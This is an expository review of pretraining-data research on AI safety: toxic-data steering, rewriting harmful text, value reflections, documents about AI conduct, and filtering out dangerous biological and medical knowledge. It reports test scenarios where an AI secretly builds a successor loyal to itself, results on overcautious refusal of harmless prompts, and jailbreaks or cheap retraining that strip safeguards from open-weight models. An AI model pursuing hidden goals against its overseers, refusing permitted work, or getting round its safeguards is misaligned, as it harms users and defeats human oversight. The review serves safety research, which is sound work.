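Researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, while keeping the amount of C4 text the same. They trained each version twice.

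They then tried several ways to make the finished models less toxic. One was steering, in which researchers find a direction in the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) that separates toxic from harmless text, then push the activations away from the toxic side while the model writes. They also tried two common forms of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

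The table gives the toxicity, from 0 to 100, of continuations of one set of prompts. The last two columns show how badly each model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Correction | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Prediction error, C4 only | Prediction error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
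| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model at first, but less toxic after every correction. With only weak steering, its text was less toxic than the C4 model's with strong steering, and its predictions worsened much less. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data, and it rose again above that share.

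Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction of its own, and 1 means that it shares one with another concept. Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for medicine. Steering the model away from toxic text would then also damage its medical answers. With N concepts in M dimensions, the highest entanglement cannot fall below

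√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, this minimum is 0.43. Giving the toy model more examples of a rare concept reduced that concept's entanglement. After the real models were trained with 25% 4chan posts, simple classifiers that read their activations were better at distinguishing toxic from harmless text, by about one percentage point on average.

Large models may not benefit in the same way. When 4chan posts made up 10% of the small corpus, they came to about 2 billion tokens. If 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus were toxic, it would contain 15 billion toxic tokens, so a large model may need no extra ones to form a clear concept of toxicity. The experiment can't show whether the share or the amount of toxic text matters, because both rose together. The 4chan models also trained on more text overall, and no comparison model received the same amount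 of extra harmless text.

Steering produced the largest gains, while supervised fine-tuning produced almost none. The toxicity scores measure abusive language, not whether a model would help someone commit fraud. The researchers did test attacks that add optimised strings of characters to 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the C4 model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

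### Rewriting harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* keeps the information in harmful documents but changes how the text presents it. Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and treated documents differently according to their safety rating:

- **Ratings 1 to 3.** A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote these documents to add context and explain the risks. For example, it turned a gallery page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
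- **Ratings 4 and 5.** A language model turned these into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and explains why. A forum post calling for attacks on a minority would become a request for such a post, followed by a refusal.
- **Moral education.** The Llama model also turned the refusal dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is harmful.
- **Tags.** In documents that remained harmful, the researchers inserted a special warning marker at 5% of the positions, so that the model learned to predict the marker near harmful text.

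The tags allow a search method called SafeBeam, which generates several continuations at once and, at each step, drops the half with the highest predicted probability of a warning tag coming next. SafeBeam is separate from the model, so anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without it.

The researchers measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. All of them almost always refused right after safety post-training. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's habit of refusing:

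| Pretraining text | Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Rated 0, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| As above, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| As above, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| As above, plus tags | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text on its own made the model less safe by this measure. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten documents lowered attack success by 10.2 percentage points. Adding refusals then lowered it by another 8.5 points, moral education by 5.1 and tags by 11.6. Each figure depends on the order of these additions. Moral education might have lowered attack success more if it had come before the refusals, since both derive from the same documents.

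The last step also added tagged examples to post-training, so it changed more than the pretraining text. Those examples would not have been enough by themselves, since attack success was about 30% when the researchers used tags only in post-training.

The changes had little effect on general ability. Average scores on nine standard tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%. The original model also refused nearly every request until it was fine-tuned on mathematics, so the benefit matters most for open-weight models and for companies that fine-tune a model for their own use.

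In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of text but varied when the rewritten and tagged material entered training. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens and saw only safe text until that material was added, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run, or never. Before post-training, the model that saw only safe text was again the least safe with ordinary sampling. Starting after 20% or 60% worked best with ordinary sampling, while SafeBeam worked best when the tags were present from the beginning. A later start also means less rewritten text in total, but safety did not simply increase with the amount. The two papers share authors, data and test methods, so the second does not independently confirm that filtering alone makes models less safe.

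### Keeping harmful documents and adding reflections

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues kept the original text of harmful documents and inserted comments on it. They started with a corpus of 500 billion tokens and selected every document that the SafeLM classifier rated 3 or higher, along with an equal amount of text that it rated harmless. The selection totaled 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus.

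For each of these documents, a language model wrote a short first-person reflection based on a constitution, a written statement of the values the researchers wanted the assistant to have. The reflections average 53 tokens, and each one appears at a random point in the document and comments only on the text before it. A forum post calling for attacks on a minority would therefore stay in the corpus, with a few sentences inserted about why such attacks are wrong. The reflections added only 0.55% to the training text.

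The same marker introduces the reflections and, later, the assistant's answers in conversation. The idea is that the model first learns a character with consistent values, and post-training then teaches it to answer users as that character.

The researchers compared models that saw the reflections throughout pretraining, only in its final stage, or not at all. Another model learned nothing from predicting the documents rated harmful. In one test, the models chose between two actions in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. The table shows how much less often the model with reflections throughout chose the risky action:

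| Model size and training text | Compared with no reflections | Compared with reflections only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | about 2 points | about 4 points |
| 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | about 18 points | about 19 points |

Reflections at the end therefore did not improve results on these dilemmas, but they were enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On jailbreak tests, models with late reflections did at least as well as models that had seen them only from the start.

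Most of the improvement on the dilemmas disappeared when post-training used ordinary answers from existing datasets instead of answers in the same style as the reflections. Another experiment gave direct evidence that the values came from pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model still cited those articles 21% as often as before, but the model without reflections never cited them.

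Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened jailbreak resistance. The success rate of a set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, whether or not a model had been trained on reflections. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples kept the rate near 2%. The improvement on the dilemmas shrank during the chemistry training but did not disappear.

The SafeLM classifier flags many harmless documents, so the model that skipped flagged documents also lost much harmless text. The results are therefore weaker evidence about toxic text than the design suggests. In smaller experiments, reflections on only the flagged documents, or only the unflagged ones, worked less well than reflections on both, so the benefit doesn't come only from comments on harmful text.

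The dilemma scores come from the probabilities the models assigned to each option, because the models often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. Minder and colleagues did not test whether the effects persist after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results and that leading developers use heavily.

### Text about AI systems behaving well or badly

A corpus also contains stories, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be shut down. This text need not be toxic, but a model that learns what AI systems typically do might apply that description to itself.

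Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on text from which a word filter had removed most discussion of AI, including science fiction villains. The filter affected 9.3% of the main corpus. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

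The researchers asked each model what it would do as an AI assistant in 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. In the misaligned option, the assistant pursues goals that conflict with those of the people in charge, for example by secretly building a successor loyal to itself. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with thousands of documents for each. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they are a better test of what the models had learned in general.

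| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The good examples often show an AI system considering the harmful option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered training data contained almost nothing about such decisions.

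Part of the effect remained after post-training. When the researchers instructed the post-trained models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model made misaligned choices on 34% of the covered questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples did better than the ordinary one after post-training, much as the 4chan model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to correct. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the models remained more misaligned after post-training.

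The good examples lowered average scores on seven capability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%. They also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found narrower benefits when such documents were added late, between the main part of pretraining and post-training. They helped when post-training fully specified the desired behaviour, but even small errors in the post-training data could undo the benefit. Describing a behaviour without giving direct examples also worked less well. The effect was considerably weaker with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning.

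### Why the results conflict

Filtering made models safer in some of these experiments and less safe in others, partly because the researchers measured different things. Longpre and colleagues tested how models continue a text, and a model that has seen little abuse rarely continues one abusively. Maini and colleagues tested whether models comply with requests. A request for a phishing email may contain no abusive words, so a model that has seen little toxic text can still comply. Maini and colleagues also used an unusually strict filter, which kept only documents rated 0 and so removed harmless pages about sensitive subjects.

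Results also differ on whether changes to pretraining protect a model during later training. The models from Maini and colleagues withstood fine-tuning on mathematics fairly well, but those from Minder and colleagues lost most of their jailbreak resistance after training on chemistry. This is possibly because the models from Maini and colleagues were trained on refusals throughout pretraining, while the others were trained on reflections, which comment on a text without refusing anything.

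The scoring differs too. Sam and colleagues, who reuse the tests from *Safety Pretraining*, average the results of five answers to each request when they sample normally. Minder and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of five answers is harmful. If a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and its answers are independent, the first method yields 10% and the second about 41%.

A model can also score well on safety because it refuses too many requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that looked harmful. On other harmless prompts, Minder and colleagues found that the same group's finished model refused 33.2%, while their own small models refused 14% to 17%. When they replaced its post-training with their own, refusals fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Some of the model's apparent safety therefore came from post-training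 that made it overcautious.

Minder and colleagues found that values had to be introduced early and that the advantage of doing so grew with scale. Yet in the larger models from Tice and colleagues, adding good examples only in the last 1% of training led to 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, close to the 13.2% for examples added throughout. Model size alone can't explain why the findings differ, but the kind of text might. Tice and colleagues used complete stories and articles about AI systems, many of them matched to the test questions, while the reflections used by Minder and colleagues were brief comments on unrelated documents.

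Differences in post-training may matter even more. Tice and colleagues used safety examples that mostly concerned dangerous requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by the AI system. Better-matched examples might have improved the ordinary model and narrowed its gap with the model trained on good conduct. The experiments that reported model sizes all used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and none included the large-scale reinforcement learning that now shapes commercial models.

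## Experiments that remove dangerous technical knowledge

Text that teaches dangerous skills is often sober scientific writing, and vaccine researchers may rely on it. The harm comes from what a reader could do with the information, so a filter has to classify text by what it teaches rather than by its tone.

Removal may also work better for knowledge than for toxicity. When Maini and colleagues used only filtering to deal with harmful text, later training weakened their models' refusals slightly more than those of a model trained on unfiltered data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that dangerous biology may be different because it depends on precise facts that appear in a small part of the corpus. A model that never sees that part has little chance of learning them, but it can write an insult or agree to a harmful request without any precise knowledge.

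Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In the studies they review, removing text about a whole field of science gave models more durable safeguards than removing toxic text or text on a narrow scientific topic. The two papers have the same lead authors.

Removing dangerous knowledge matters most for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, block users and withdraw the model. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Anyone with a copy can switch off the screening and retrain the model,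 and users have published thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards removed. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred training steps, often fewer, undo the safeguards that developers add in post-training.

### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialised text. They trained one model on all of this data and the others on filtered versions, topped up so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

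In the filter's cascade, a neural classifier checked what a word list had flagged. Running it took a day and a half on 80 GPUs. In the two main filtered models, however, the researchers used the classifier only for the final part of one model's training. Everywhere else they deleted every document that the word list flagged:

| Model | First 500 billion tokens | Last 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
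| Strong filter | word list only, 8.42% of documents removed | word list only, 9.36% removed |
| Weak filter | word list only, 8.42% removed | word list and classifier, 4.96% removed |

In the last 50 billion tokens, the classifier cleared about 47% of the documents that the word list had flagged. If the classifier was right, the strong filter deleted nearly as many harmless documents as relevant ones. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to miss as few relevant documents as possible.

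The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about harmless biology related to the dangerous kind. A model's score is a proxy for knowledge that nobody wants to test directly. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers made two harder versions. One kept 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions and required the model to rate each answer without seeing the rest.

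When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also did worse than the unfiltered model, but a post-training method called circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes dangerous text. Neither filtering nor circuit breaking had much effect on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

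### Resistance to retraining

The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by retraining each model on up to 305 million tokens of related scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with post-training safeguards. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged. Many organisations retrain open-weight models for innocent reasons, so a safeguard offers little protection if retraining on Wikipedia can remove it.

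The resistance looks less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of these retraining runs costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, but they argue that good training text would be the bottleneck. The WMDP questions and documents, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to produce, and they argue that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. It is unknown how good the text would have to be, and the argument is weaker for a subject whose literature is already public and well organised.

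The unfiltered model was weak. The researchers stopped training once it answered half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and they did not teach any of the models to follow instructions. The results therefore cover factual recall and provide little evidence about whether a filtered model could help someone plan or troubleshoot laboratory work.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if the prompt contains it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered each question once without the abstract and once with it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

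Circuit breaking helped here because it also disrupted the models' handling of biology text in the prompt. Models with both safeguards resisted most attacks better than models with only one. None withstood an attack that combined retraining with a supplied abstract.

A person who can find a dangerous document with a search engine can read it without a model, so the model adds less. A capable model could still explain the document or adapt it to the reader's situation, but the multiple-choice questions did not test either ability.

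The researchers also tried teaching the models false information. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the last part of training. The false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which made guessing easier.

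### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a long article about cycling includes three sentences on treating a broken collarbone, a filter that removes whole medical documents must either keep those sentences or discard the entire article. Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2 learned some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English pages that contained only fragments of French.

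In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested a filter that removes only the relevant tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models trained on FineWeb-Edu while preserving related knowledge, especially biology.

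Labelling every token by hand would be impractical, so the researchers used a tool that splits the internal activations of a Google model into thousands of features, each with a short description. They selected 600 features related to medicine and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". The researchers trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it on the corpus. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, which it needs to distinguish a computer virus from a biological one.

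The experiment treated medical tokens in two ways. Masking kept the token as context but did not train the model to predict it. Removal also replaced the token with a placeholder, and it worked better. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

The largest models trained with token filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects. In free conversation, one filtered model produced the false statement that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

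### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford summarise the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose that a filtered model, trained with an amount of computation C, reaches a certain prediction error on medical text. An unfiltered model would reach the same error with a smaller amount, C₀. The slowdown is

C / C₀

For the model with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that $1 of training on unfiltered text produces a model that predicts medical papers as well as one trained on filtered text for $7,000.

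The figure can also be converted to model size. These models trained on an amount of text proportional to their number of parameters, so computation grew with the square of the size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so in medicine the filtered model was roughly equal to an unfiltered one with 21 million parameters. For document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 appears to be extrapolated beyond the measured models and is less certain than the gap between the two methods.

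The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little the model learned, not how much work it would take to restore the knowledge. The retraining test measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much as a model that had gone through unlearning, a kind of post-training meant to erase knowledge. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearned model.

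Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models, mostly because unfiltered models improve at medicine faster than filtered ones as they grow. This does not mean that larger filtered models know less medicine than smaller ones.

### Noisy labels and refusals

The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold so that it removes more text, including harmless text. Larger models then learned enough about other subjects from the remaining text, although every model lost some general ability under the stricter filters.

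Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, instead of individual tokens, produced filters that were only slightly worse. This makes the method more practical for subjects without a ready-made set of features.

Studies of toxicity had raised the worry that a model that hasn't learned a subject cannot recognise it well enough to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model only had to learn the difference between familiar and unfamiliar words. This is easier than recognising abuse, which consists largely of common words.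 However, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

The two studies described so far used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In work at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

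Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, nor did scores for chemistry and biology, the subjects that a harsher filter damaged most. The company does not give the model's size or the share of text removed. Because the unfiltered model was not far above chance, the experiment does not show how much filtering would lower the score of a model that knew the subject well.

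Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on synthetic test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. Chen and colleagues instead used a small trained classifier and, in one variant, had Claude check the documents it flagged. Surprisingly, models trained on the corpus from that variant did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. The synthetic documents probably differed from real pages, so a developer who checks a filter only on synthetic examples could choose the wrong one.

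### Replications and a failure

In 2026 two teams confirmed parts of these results. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The subjects to remove or keep were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects and were more resistant to a fixed amount of retraining. Their general ability stayed close to that of unfiltered models.

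Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment at up to 1 billion parameters and added a step called suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting some of the medical text that the filter had removed. The table gives the amount of medical text, in thousands of tokens, that each model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model:

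| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then unlearning | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1.03 billion | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

The first column shows that at the largest size, just 100,000 tokens, about as much text as one novel, made up for the filter. *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens. The measures differ, since a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas the biology questions require facts. Token filtering gave about 2.2 times the resistance of document filtering here, compared with nearly nine times for Rathi and Radford. However, Rathi and Radford's largest model was bigger, and Glarou and Jaggi changed the strength of their token filter at the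 largest size.

Suppression raised the amount twentyfold in the largest model. On medical questions, though, its lead over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer retraining run, so part of the benefit may be that the model takes longer to relearn the style of the papers.

The best-known failure is OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company cut several biology datasets by about half and reused a weapons filter from GPT-4o. The paper found no substantial difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without the same cut. This is weak evidence about complete removal, because halving a dataset leaves most widely reported facts in the corpus, though they appear less often.

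### Protein models

Some of the most relevant models are trained on biological sequences rather than prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in such strings. Researchers use these models to design proteins and to predict the effects of mutations. The models are small, and developers usually release their parameters. Filtering the training data is already the usual safeguard. For example, the developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out many viral sequences.

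Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the effects of this by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their filters ranged from the mildest, which removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries), to the strictest, which removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

The filters worsened predictions for viral proteins, more so in larger models, and left those for other proteins almost unchanged. One test measured the rank correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, which is 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with one. For other proteins, it rose by the same amount with and without the filter.

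The strictest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the mildest but did only 1.6 times as much damage to viral predictions in the 650-million-parameter model. Most of the damage was to predictions for a single family of viruses, the one the unfiltered models had predicted best.

Retraining on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one GPU and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. It excludes the work of collecting the sequences, which is small for proteins because most of the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and their tests measure prediction,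 not the ability to cause harm.

### Whether models can rebuild what the filter removed

Critics of filtering point out that dangerous knowledge is often a combination of harmless parts. A model that has learned general microbiology, chemistry and laboratory practice might infer the dangerous knowledge from these. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem and cite experiments in which models inferred facts that their training data implied but did not state.

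So far, the models have recovered little of the removed knowledge from harmless text. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Larger models learn more from the same text, so the gap should have closed if harmless text were enough. In Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models, the gap on medical questions stayed about the same. The protein models needed examples from a viral family to do well on it, and removing one family had little effect on the others.

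However, in one experiment, a filtered protein model recovered some of the ability it lacked by training on data that the filter allows. Maiwald and colleagues trained the model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, and it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. An unfiltered model gained even more from the same training and stayed ahead.

None of these models could reason through a long problem step by step, the way current commercial models can. A model that can spend hours combining textbook facts might reconstruct more of the removed knowledge than one that answers immediately, but no experiment described here tested this.

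### The loss of useful science

Texts about dangerous biology share terms, concepts and chains of cause and effect with texts about harmless biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that neither word lists nor unlearning can separate the two cleanly.

General test scores hardly moved in these studies, but developers should also check neighbouring subjects. In the largest models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, document filtering raised the error on biology questions by about a third as much as on medical ones. Token filtering raised both errors more, in the same proportion. With suppression, the error on biology questions rose only about a seventh as much as on medical ones. A filter for a narrow part of virology would remove much less than a filter for all of medicine, but benchmarks with a few hundred biology questions might not detect damage to the closest specialities that a vaccine researcher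 would notice.

*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes keeping the hazardous sentences and placing a marker before each one, so that the model learns the science and can learn which answers to refuse. This suits a company that controls access to its model, but it does not solve the problem for open-weight models, because the knowledge stays in the parameters. Chen and colleagues make the same point about earlier methods that tag text instead of removing it, and warn that jailbreaks may extract the knowledge.

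### Defenders who need the same knowledge

People who build vaccines or protect computer networks need some of the same knowledge as attackers. The overlap is especially close in computer security, where fixing a weakness and exploiting it both start with finding it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit such abilities at all.

The usual answer is to give different users different models. A company could offer the public a filtered model and give vetted laboratories an unfiltered one. It could also exploit the weakness that *Deep Ignorance* exposed by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library, where the model could look up dangerous material only for trusted users.

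Training a separate model for each group takes a lot of compute, so Roland and colleagues designed a method that needs less. They add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always changes, while the rest of the model changes only about half the time. Most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module, which the developer can switch off for the public or delete before releasing the parameters.

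In a model with 800 million parameters, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering, and the result was about as resistant to retraining. A single training run covered every combination of subjects, whereas filtering would have required a separate run for each of the five combinations tested. The researchers did not test how well the modules work after post-training, and they acknowledge that some abilities may overlap too much to separate. The method also does not help defenders who depend on open-weight models and have not been approved as trusted users.

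### What a filter misses

A filter removes what its developers thought to look for. In the protein experiments, filtering had little effect on viral families that the filter did not cover, so a list of known threats would give little protection against a new one. Removing a whole field covers more unforeseen cases but does more harm to science.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds tokens about medicine, which are not always the tokens from which a model learns medicine. A model may also learn medicine from text that does not look medical.

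Roland and colleagues tested how well filtering works when the filter misses half the material. They removed the labels from half of the training data, so unlabelled papers on the sensitive subjects stayed in the corpus. The filtered model then predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training, so the filter achieved very little. With modules the figure was 60%, probably because a module that has already specialised in virology also absorbs much of the unlabelled virology.

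Suppression might also catch some of what a filter misses. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to only part of the removed medical text, but their models became worse at medicine in general, including at answering exam questions.

A more political objection concerns who chooses which subjects to remove. *Position* (2026) argues that the same methods would let a government or company remove historical events or unwelcome opinions from what models know. If the filtered dataset is public, the gap can spread to other developers' models without those developers knowing. The experiments offer no technical answer to this objection, because a filter that can remove medicine can also remove other subjects. An outsider can check the choice only if the developer explains what it removed. For dangerous biology, full openness carries its own risk, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered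 out.

### The distance to 15 trillion tokens

The tested corpora are small by current standards. Where a study gives only model sizes, the table assumes the usual 20 tokens per parameter:

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 1/27 |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | about 100 billion | 1/150 |
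| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | about 36 billion | 1/400 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | about 21 billion | 1/700 |

A filter that catches a fixed share of dangerous documents misses more of them in a larger corpus. Suppose again that one document in 10 million has workable instructions for something dangerous, and that a filter catches 90% of these. At 700 tokens per document, a corpus of 550 billion tokens contains about 79 of them, and 8 get past the filter. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 2,100, and more than 200 get past. To let through only 8 of those, the filter would have to catch 99.6%, and it would delete far more harmless documents.

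Whether a model would learn more from 200 missed documents than from 8 depends on how it learns from rare text. The Hubble experiments suggest that the additional ordinary text would weaken each document's effect. But the missed documents may reinforce one another by describing the same method in different words. Larger models also remember more from fewer examples. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses.

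Their own results are mildly reassuring. Filtering became more effective from their smallest model to their largest, even though the corpus grew about thirtyfold and the amount of medical text that the classifier missed must have grown with it. However, a few thousand stray sentences teach only a small part of a subject as large as medicine, whereas a single document may contain an entire dangerous procedure.

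## What developers disclose about their filtering and what the law asks of them

Only the developers of the largest corpora know what they removed, so outsiders depend on the technical reports that companies publish with their models. These reports are weaker evidence than the experiments described so far, because they usually list the filters but seldom give the share of harmful documents caught. Outsiders cannot check how well the filters worked without the unfiltered text.

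Touvron and colleagues reported that Meta had left sites known to hold a lot of personal information out of Llama 2's corpus, but had not filtered the rest for toxicity. They wanted the model to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and they worried that heavy filtering would accidentally remove some groups' writing. For Llama 3, Meta reported that it also excluded adult sites and sites it rated as harmful.

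*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model that the Chinese company JD.com trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. The company blocked known malicious sites, expanded its detection of personal data, and added a classifier for "policy-prohibited" text. The paper does not define the policy, which could cover pornography, political content or both.

| Model | What the developer reports removing | What it reports about the result |
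|---|---|---|
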